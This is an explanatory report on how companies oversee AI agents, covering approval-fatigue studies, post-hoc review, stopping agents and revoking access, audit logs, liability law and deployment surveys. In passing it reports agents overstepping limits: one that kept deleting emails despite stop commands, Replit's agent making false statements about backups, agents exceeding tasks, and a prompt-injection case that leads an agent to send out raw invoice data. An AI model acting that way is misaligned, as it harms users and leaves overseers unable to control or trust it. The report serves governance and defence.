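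Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

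The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, so they might have been more careful at work. Anthropic was also promoting a product that replaces these prompts. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within the same kind of session is what we would expect if habit were the cause.

Many requests also lack the information needed to judge them. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. In other cases, the danger comes from what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name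 all look fine.

They tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
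| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. That version also took twice as long to review as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 300 requests would take a reviewer nearly three hours.

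Agents could ask for approval less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some probably wanted a different design, but they were evidently reading the plans.

Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw fewer requests but blocked only about 40% of those actions.

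That group had mostly put the decision off, choosing "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 133 times out of 199. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, partly because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the rule-setting group. Some people may also have been happy for the assistant to do a little extra. But participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so a company can't judge an approval system by asking its staff whether they feel in control.

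Software can make the habit of hurried approval worse by learning from it. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or time pressure. If a tool turned ten hurried approvals into a standing permission, it would set a policy that the user never deliberately chose.

### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

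Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. Claude analyzed the reasons for the interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more help. The figures come mostly from software work, where people can test the results before releasing them.

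Watching an agent prevents harm only if the person can react in time. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to judge even the shortest request, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. An approval step avoids this problem because the action doesn't run until the person approves it.

Even when there is time to stop an agent, the stop command has to work. In the email incident, which Yan recounts, a director of alignment at Meta had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to "confirm before acting". It began deleting her inbox anyway and kept going despite her repeated commands to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to get to her computer to end the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Her rule and her stop commands were both messages that the model had to interpret. A stop control should instead act on the harness or the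 server, and the person on duty should be able to use it from anywhere.

### Reviewing afterwards

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the dominant approach in agent products was for users to check the agent's work only at the end. This takes the least attention and suits work that nobody will use until someone has checked it. But the reviewer has to find any mistakes in finished work that looks right.

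Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether 36 programmers would catch defects in a coding agent's work. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

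The time programmers spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after one where the checks had failed, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

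The programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second half, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but a company could easily try showing its reviewers the errors they missed.

### Which actions need approval first

A person should approve an agent's action beforehand if the company couldn't undo it, or if it would cause serious harm before anyone noticed. A person must also approve any action that commits the company to something new, even if the sum is small. People can review most other work afterward.

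| Action | When a person should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code on a separate branch | Afterwards | Customers don't get the code until someone merges it |
| Paying a routine invoice under a tested cap | Afterwards, from a sample | The cap limits the loss |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Beforehand | Later payments would all go to the new account |
| Deleting live data | Beforehand, unless the system delays deletion | The deletion takes seconds |
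| Sending customer records to an outsider | Beforehand | The company can't take back the disclosure |
| Renewing a contract | Beforehand | The agent's task doesn't include making commitments |

OpenAI's checklist is stricter in places, calling for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. If a person made every check, a busy support team would again face hundreds of approval requests a day. Automated limits can handle routine cases and leave unusual ones for people.

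OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. "Delete the storage that holds the live bookings database" is much easier to refuse than a line of code containing a random identifier. Hossain and colleagues also repeat the user's original restriction word for word, and check again if the details change after approval. Otherwise, the agent could make a different payment from the one the person approved.

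A refusal also needs to make clear how much it rules out. If a reviewer rejects a command that deletes a folder, the agent may look for a different command with the same result. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

After an agent is stopped, its access token may still work in another service, and revoking the token doesn't halt work already under way. OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations.

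Suppose an invoice agent starts paying false invoices. It has already sent the bank a batch of 200 payments and passed an access token to a second agent, which is preparing more. If the company stops only the first agent, the second can keep paying. Revoking the token alone would block new requests, but the bank may still process the batch it has accepted. The company has to stop both agents, revoke the token and ask the bank to cancel the batch.

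Some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after the company stops issuing new ones. Responders therefore need to try the old token and confirm that the payment system rejects it. They also need to look for half-finished work, since an agent stopped midway through moving records may leave some in the old system and some in the new.

OpenAI sets out four stages for handling an incident: stop, contain, recover and learn. It recommends practising them before giving agents broad autonomy, and removing only as much access as needed to deal with the problem. If an agent is making false payments, for example, cutting off every agent in the company would stop the payments, but staff who expect that much disruption may hesitate to act. Software can carry out simple containment steps that the company has approved in advance, while people decide on serious or unclear cases.

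### What a record must contain

After an incident, a reviewer has to work out what the agent did and on whose authority. The table applies OpenAI's minimum contents to the invoice agent that renewed a subscription for $1,200.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the work, which agent did it and the task | An accounts clerk, the invoice agent, "process this week's invoices" |
| The relevant information and rules | The renewal notice and the payment policy in force that day |
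| The action and its destination | A payment of $1,200 to the software supplier |
| Approvals and automatic checks | Supplier and amount checks passed, with no human approval |
| The result | The payment went through and the contract renewed for a year |

With all five entries, a reviewer can see that the agent was asked to process invoices and that its action resulted in a new contract. A bank statement would show only an ordinary payment to a known supplier. The record also needs identifiers that connect it to the company's other security logs. If a person approved the action, it makes sense to keep a copy of what they saw, because the word "approved" doesn't show whether the request mentioned a contract.

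The record of an agent's actions should come from the systems that carried them out. Hossain and colleagues' monitor logs the agent's calls and their effects, and never uses the agent's description of them. Such descriptions can be false, as when Replit's agent made false statements about its backups. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log.

Keeping full transcripts creates a different risk, because they may contain customers' medical details or passwords. OpenAI suggests storing references and decisions while limiting sensitive content. Logging alone also doesn't stop a harmful action. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

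Public incident records contain even less detail. Wang and colleagues note that neither of their databases records how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. A company that records these details can find out whether its own approval steps work.

### Whether approval should last

One view is that having people approve an agent's actions is a temporary burden, which companies should remove as technical controls improve. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model that checks each risky action. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that it had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943.

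In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, though it was still optional for Enterprise customers then. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its similar mode lead to at least one interruption. The realistic alternative to such a check is often no check, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission prompts switched off.

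Both companies sell agents that are more useful when they run uninterrupted, but Anthropic also publishes evidence against relying on the check alone. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

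Anthropic accepts that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI goes further, arguing that advisory checks, such as a review model, should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. It wants enforced limits, with independent approval for anything outside the agent's task.

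The two positions are partly about different uses of approval. When approval serves to catch dangerous commands, the evidence favours automation, at least over people who have clicked through 50 prompts. But approval can also be how someone with authority makes a decision for the company. A model can flag that renewing a subscription creates a contract, but it can't give the finance director's consent. Flagging also doesn't always prevent excessive actions. In a third group in Yan's study, the model passed all seven excessive actions to a person for a decision, and people still approved 46% of them.

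Technical limits can reduce the number of actions that need prior approval. Once Railway's API gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, a person could review deletions the next morning and still save the data. A payment cap makes it reasonable to check small refunds in batches. Contracts and disclosures still need prior approval, because the harm is complete as soon as the other party has the signature or the data. Most companies make few enough of these decisions for someone to read each request properly.

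## Who answers for the damage: law, contracts and insurance

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be sued, buy insurance or pay for the damage it causes. The cost falls on the company that deployed it, a supplier or the harmed customer. Before trusting an agent, a company therefore needs to know how much of the possible damage it would have to pay for.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on this question came from a dispute over a chatbot's answer and involved less than a thousand dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of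 the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website, which stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

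In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another. Rivers took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

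The airline also pointed out that the correct information was on another page. Rivers saw no reason for customers to trust that page more than the chatbot, or to check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy of them.

Moffatt had claimed $880, but Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages because the discounted fares would have included taxes and charges that Moffatt had left out. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

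### What the decision leaves open

A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one hardly tested the airline's main argument. An employee represented Air Canada, and the airline provided no information about how its chatbot worked. A commentary on the lawyer Barry Sookman's website, also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and it is hard to see why a company would be less responsible for a system it had also allowed to make payments.

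But an agent that acts raises questions that the chatbot didn't. Rivers compensated Moffatt for misleading information and did not decide whether a chatbot can commit a company to a contract. If an invoice agent renews a $1,200 subscription, the company can argue that the contract doesn't bind it because nobody with the power to sign contracts agreed to it. The supplier can answer that it received an ordinary order and a valid payment from a customer's account, and had no way of knowing that software had made the decision. A company would be wise to assume that it might lose.

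The company may also be the first to lose money. Moffatt lost money and had to pursue the airline for it, but if an agent refunds the wrong customer, the company has to recover the money, possibly from someone who has already spent it in good faith.

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not say what would have been enough. A company whose agent makes one mistake in a thousand could argue that it tested the agent properly and that no system is perfect. It would need test results and action records to support this. The argument would be much weaker if the company already knew about the fault. Air Canada noted the chatbot's error after Moffatt complained, so another customer misled in the same way a year later would have had a stronger case.

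The decision also doesn't establish whether clear terms and conditions would have protected the airline, since Rivers never saw them.

### When a supplier runs the agent

OpenAI states that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. That position suits a company that sells agents, but IMDA, which doesn't sell them, also holds deployers accountable. OpenAI's guide divides the practical work according to who runs the agent.

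| | The company runs the agent | A supplier runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | The model's supplier | The model's supplier |
| Running and securing the harness | The company | Usually the supplier, which must also keep its customers' data apart |
| Protecting credentials | The company | The supplier, for any it stores |
| Deciding who may use the agent, what it can access and when it needs approval | The company | The company |

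The last row is the same in both columns. A company that buys a hosted agent hands over much of the work of running it but still makes the decisions about access. Excess access was the only weakness common to all four agent accidents compared earlier. The company also keeps this responsibility in mixed arrangements. For example, if a supplier's agent sends requests through a connector on the company's own servers, the company is still responsible for the connector.

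Dividing the work doesn't settle who pays when several parties contribute to the same accident. The PocketOS deletion involved Crane's stored token, Railway's API, Cursor's agent and Anthropic's model. A traveller whose booking disappeared would probably have complained to the car rental company, which chose PocketOS but not Railway, Cursor or Anthropic.

IMDA recommends using contracts to settle matters such as security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection. If a supplier won't agree to adequate terms, the company should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. IMDA also suggests asking suppliers for logs of the agent's tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. Without these, the company may be unable to prove who made a mistake.

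MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, also limits agents built into suppliers' products. By default, they can act only within their own supplier's systems. MSD reasons that suppliers have tested their agents in their own products but may not have fully tested actions that cross between products. The limit also means that fewer companies are involved in any dispute when something goes wrong inside one product.

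Responsibility can also be unclear within a company. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divides it for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. An owner is responsible for ensuring that the use is appropriate and properly overseen, a technology risk team advises on controls, and the developers build and monitor the system. Subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. IMDA presents this as an example of good practice but doesn't measure how well it works.

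IMDA wants each agent's identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent can't answer for anything either, so a person or department still has to be responsible for it.

### What contracts and insurance can cover

A contract with a supplier can move the cost between the two companies, but it doesn't normally remove the rights of a customer who never signed it. If Air Canada had bought its chatbot from a software firm, Moffatt could still have claimed against the airline, which could then have tried to recover the $812.02 from the firm.

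How much a company can recover depends on its contract with the supplier. Business software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. Suppose a company pays $30,000 a year for a refund agent, which then issues $150,000 in unjustified refunds. With a limit of one year's fees, the company would recover at most $30,000, even if the supplier accepted all the blame.

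An enforced $2,000 cap on total refunds would have kept the entire loss below the supplier's liability limit. It would also have limited the loss if the supplier had denied responsibility or gone bankrupt. A company negotiating a liability clause should also look for cheap technical limits that make the clause less important.

Whether insurance covers a loss depends on the policy's wording, much of which concerns who lost the money and why. Liability insurance covers claims that others make against the company, but it doesn't normally replace money the company itself has lost. It might therefore cover compensation to a misled customer but not the $150,000 in refunds.

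Coverage may also depend on what caused the loss. If an attacker planted an instruction that led the agent to pay the refunds, a policy covering fraud or cyberattacks might apply. If the agent misread the refund rules, there was no fraud or attack for that policy to cover. A policy that covers employees' mistakes may not help either, because an agent isn't an employee. Some policies may also exclude all losses involving AI.

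A general question such as "Does this policy cover AI?" is therefore unlikely to get a useful answer. The company could instead ask the insurer, in writing, about specific events:

- The agent deletes a live customer database, with no attacker involved.
- It pays a false invoice because of an instruction hidden in the document.
- It renews a contract that nobody approved.
- It gives a customer a refund policy that doesn't exist.

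To set a price, an insurer would want to know how often such losses happen and how large they could be. It can't learn the frequency from published incident records, so it has to guess. It also has to guess the size, unless the company can show a tested limit, such as the refund cap, that makes the largest loss easier to estimate.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents. The Act has no separate category for them. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

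The EU has required chatbots and other interactive AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A support bot that signs its emails "Sam", as Cursor's did, would now have to tell customers in the EU that it is AI.

The main duties for companies that use AI have not yet taken effect. They concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment, education and access to essential services. The EU planned to apply the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 but postponed them in a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which it published in July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* cites delays in writing the technical standards as one reason. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or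 from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system in their work. The table applies the main duties to an agent that screens job applicants, using illustrative examples.

| Duty | What it could mean for the recruitment agent |
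|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | The company doesn't use a tool designed to sort applications to choose whom to dismiss |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | A recruiter can overrule a rejection and has time to read the application |
| Use relevant and representative input data, where the company controls it | The agent doesn't compare applicants for a sales job with a list of past engineers |
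| Monitor the system, and suspend it and report it if it may present a risk | The company stops using the agent if it appears to reject applicants because of their age |
| Report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider | Staff know whom to contact before an incident happens |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months, where the company controls them | The company can still examine a rejection when the applicant complains in month five |
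| Tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them | Applicants learn that an AI system helped to assess them |

These duties depend mainly on what the system is for, so they don't closely follow blast radius. A recruitment agent that only reads and ranks applications could be high-risk under the Act, while a coding agent that can wipe the company's live database probably isn't, unless it also has a high-risk use. A company can therefore comply fully with the Act and still have an accident like the one at PocketOS.

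Borderline cases are still uncertain. The Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to complete them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies to every deployer. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to support staff in developing that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

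### Voluntary guidance in the United States and Singapore

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary, so the initiative itself doesn't impose any duties on companies that use agents. The work on identity was still under way in late October, when Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on the subject.

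In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published more specific advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The practices include collecting evidence, notifying the people affected and the government, and checking that containment works before restarting an agent.

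The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits. Like "safety failure", the term excludes actions directed by an attacker.

NIST hasn't settled how to divide responsibility either. In May it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

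Singapore's framework is further along. The government launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks before deployment, make people accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

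Voluntary guidance can still affect a dispute. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might ask why it ignored well-known official advice, such as IMDA's recommendation to require human approval before permanently deleting data. A customer or insurer can also make such advice binding by writing it into a contract.

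## How these concerns decide what companies deploy

Companies must decide what an agent may do before courts and insurers settle who pays for its mistakes. The most detailed evidence on what they decide comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley, IBM, the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and other institutions.

### What companies were running in 2025

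Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in live use or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so most figures cover fewer than 86 systems.

| Finding | Based on |
|---|---|
| 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 surveyed systems |
| 74% rely on people to check the output | 31 surveyed systems |
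| 52% use a model judge, often alongside people | 31 surveyed systems |
| 52% mainly serve the company's own employees | 67 surveyed systems |
| 75% have no benchmark set, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known answers | 20 case studies |

Nearly half the agents stop within five steps. Short runs give errors less chance to add up. Teams also limited steps because long runs were slow and the agents' plans were unpredictable. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, the typical number of steps rose, so agents that reach users seem to have less freedom than those that don't.

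Teams without a benchmark set relied on users' feedback, monitoring, and trials that compared two versions of the agent. In regulated fields there was often no public data to test on, and building a test set took months. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had people review some of the work. In some teams, an expert reviewed the answers the judge scored with low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

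Of the 20 teams, 16 used fixed workflows. In one insurance workflow, the agent always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step, but the developers chose the steps and their order. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in a sandbox, and its code had to pass strict automated tests before going live.

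Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in online services and writes a bug report, and engineers decide what to change. Three teams used sandboxes, and another put a simplified interface between the agent and the live systems. One team gave its agent the same permissions as its user, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Teams also released agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there did less harm and colleagues could step in.

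All these agents had reached users, and a team whose equally restricted agent failed would not appear in the results, so the study can't establish that the restrictions led to deployment. Pan and colleagues recruited people largely through their own professional networks and events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The samples are also small. With 31 answers, chance alone could put the 74% figure off by 15 percentage points. Pan and colleagues advise readers to treat the study as evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as a measure of how common each practice is.

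The study is also old for this field. Interviewees named models including Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### Cheap, visible and reversible failures

Respondents named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge far more often than anything else. According to Pan and colleagues, unreliable agents still reached users because teams restrict what the agents can do and where they work. These restrictions suggest that companies choose tasks where mistakes do little harm, are easy to notice and can be undone. For example, a wrong bug report wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, but the engineer is likely to notice the mistake, and the live system hasn't changed.

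Some agents in the study don't fit this pattern. About 40% mainly serve customers, and 69% retrieve confidential data, which a company can't make secret again after a leak. A voice agent on a phone call speaks before anyone can check its words. People may notice an AI insurance agent's mistakes only when someone loses money or a patient waits too long for approval.

Other protections explain some of these exceptions. In insurance, nurses work with the agents' output, and customer-facing agents tend to follow fixed sequences of actions and require approval at critical points. The protection for confidential data looks weaker. One team that handles medical records relied on a contract that bars the model's supplier from training on them, but that doesn't prevent the agent from showing one patient's record to another patient.

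Interviewees said they put quality ahead of security, and often relied on restrictions such as read-only access for security. Some companies have probably deployed agents whose worst failure would be expensive and irreversible, because a company can only choose tasks based on the failures it has thought of. PocketOS did so because its founder didn't know that the token in his files could delete a database.

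Trust may be only one reason companies choose simple internal tasks. Among the surveyed teams, 80% wanted higher productivity and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. A team can measure within weeks how much time an agent saves, but showing that risk has fallen takes much longer. Some companies might therefore start with work whose benefit they can prove, even if they would trust an agent with more.

### Whether companies have loosened the limits

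Coding agents now work alone for longer. agentlab-fun's *Anthropic Research* reports that the longest one in a thousand runs of Anthropic's Claude Code nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Long coding runs can still meet the same three conditions, because tests expose many mistakes and a separate branch keeps mistakes away from customers.

Human involvement was still common in early 2026. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the same Anthropic research, a person was involved in 73% of tool calls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of research and products, found approval steps in 15 production systems. Approval steps and limits on an agent's scope were the most widely deployed controls in industry.

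More recent surveys by the news site VentureBeat suggest that companies became more cautious during the summer. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that in July, 75% of companies using autonomous agents already let them make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. In August, that share was down to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

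Companies probably didn't change their minds that quickly. VentureBeat surveyed a different self-selected group of readers and panel members each month, and the August group, with 140 people, included more who make the final decision on buying AI. The change in respondents doesn't explain the whole drop, because the figure also fell from 88% to 61% among those decision-makers. The 56% also combines what companies already do with what they plan to do. Only 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes.

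In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before release had seen an agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Tests can still be useful after such a failure, but passing them isn't a good enough reason to remove every other check.

### What review is worth

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong, at an average loss of $300 per error. A person can review an invoice for $4 and catches 90% of the errors. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) Without any review, the company loses

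10,000 × 1% × $300 = $30,000 a month.

Reviewing every invoice costs $40,000 and still misses a tenth of the errors, which cost another $3,000. The $43,000 total is more than the errors would cost with no review. Full review would be cheaper only if the agent got more than about 1.5% of invoices wrong.

Losses are rarely spread evenly. Suppose a tenth of the invoices, such as large ones and those from new suppliers, carries 80% of the losses, or $24,000. Reviewing only those 1,000 invoices costs $4,000 and prevents 90% of that $24,000:

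$4,000 + $30,000 − $21,600 = $12,400.

Each $4 review now prevents an average loss of $21.60. Reviewing one of the remaining invoices would prevent a loss of only 60 cents.

The saving depends on reviewing the right tenth of the invoices. If the company picked 1,000 at random, the total would be $31,300, slightly more than with no review. To choose well, it needs records of where past losses occurred. The agent's confidence may not help much, since the Princeton study found that many agents can barely distinguish their successes from their failures.

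A 90% catch rate is also optimistic for people who review invoices all day. If they caught only half the errors, reviewing the riskiest tenth would cost $22,000 in total, which is still better than no review.

### Adding a rare disaster

The calculation so far leaves out the worst case. Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each month that a fault or an attack redirects $20 million of payments. The expected loss, meaning the average over a very large number of months, is $20,000 a month. Reviewing individual invoices may not prevent the redirection if the invoices are correct but the stored bank details are wrong.

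The company's payment system could cap the total that goes to new or changed bank accounts until someone has confirmed those accounts. If that limits the loss in a disaster to $100,000, the expected loss falls to $100 a month. The company can't cap all payments at $100,000, because its genuine payments come to far more.

| | Ordinary errors and review | With the rare disaster | With the disaster capped |
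|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $30,000 | $50,000 | $30,100 |
| Review everything | $43,000 | $63,000 | $43,100 |
| Review the riskiest tenth | $12,400 | $32,400 | $12,500 |

Confirming bank accounts takes staff time, but even if it cost $2,000 a month, the cap would save nearly ten times as much.

The cap also makes the company's guess about the probability less important. Nobody knows whether the true chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100. The higher chance would raise the expected monthly loss from $20,000 to $200,000 without the cap, but only from $100 to $1,000 with it, which would hardly affect the decision.

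An average also doesn't show what the disaster would do to a particular company. At one in 1,000 a month, the chance of at least one such loss in five years is about 6%. A $20 million loss would bankrupt a company with $5 million in reserve, though a large bank could absorb it. The smaller company should want the cap even if the cap cost more than $20,000 a month.

### The case for keeping agents narrow

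One view is that companies should keep agents to small, well-defined jobs. A company can test a narrow agent thoroughly and work out the largest loss the agent could cause. Both are much harder for an agent with a browser and an employee's login.

Agents also lack information that people in the company take for granted. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses problems in recommendation systems and drafts changes, but a human operator decides whether to make them. The developers kept that arrangement partly because some diagnoses made sense in themselves but broke business rules the agent couldn't see. In other cases, the operators had reasons nobody had written down, such as an upcoming marketing campaign or a regulatory freeze.

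A more capable model wouldn't have known about the campaign either. The example comes from a pilot of 16 runs over eight days, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. A company could prevent some of these mistakes by giving the agent more information, but employees hear about many things that are never written down.

The main objection to narrow agents is that they may not be worth the effort. The research firm Gartner (2025) argues that many of the jobs companies consider giving to agents don't need them, and recommends ordinary automation for routine workflows. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) argues that adding agents to existing workflows saves time on individual tasks but doesn't transform the business.

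McKinsey's latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), gives this objection some support. Nearly three-quarters of the companies with the highest returns from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But the high-return group has only 92 respondents, who assessed their own companies, and a redesigned workflow can still use narrow agents. The high-return companies were also much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions, so tight control doesn't seem to rule out high returns.

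### Widening access in stages

Companies can also start an agent on narrow tasks and give it more access as evidence accumulates. Forrester recommends starting with limited tasks that have approval steps and a way to undo mistakes, and widening autonomy "only when the controls earn it".

Gartner (2026) describes four levels of autonomy that could serve as stages. It warns against applying the same controls at every level, because staff turn to unapproved tools when simple agents are too restricted, and serious failures can occur when autonomous agents are controlled too loosely. The table applies the levels to an invoice agent, with illustrative evidence for each move between levels.

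| Gartner's level | What the invoice agent does | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads invoices and answers questions from the employee using it | Its answers are correct on a sample that includes unusual invoices |
| Advise | Proposes payments, which a clerk makes | Its proposals match the decisions of clerks who haven't seen them |
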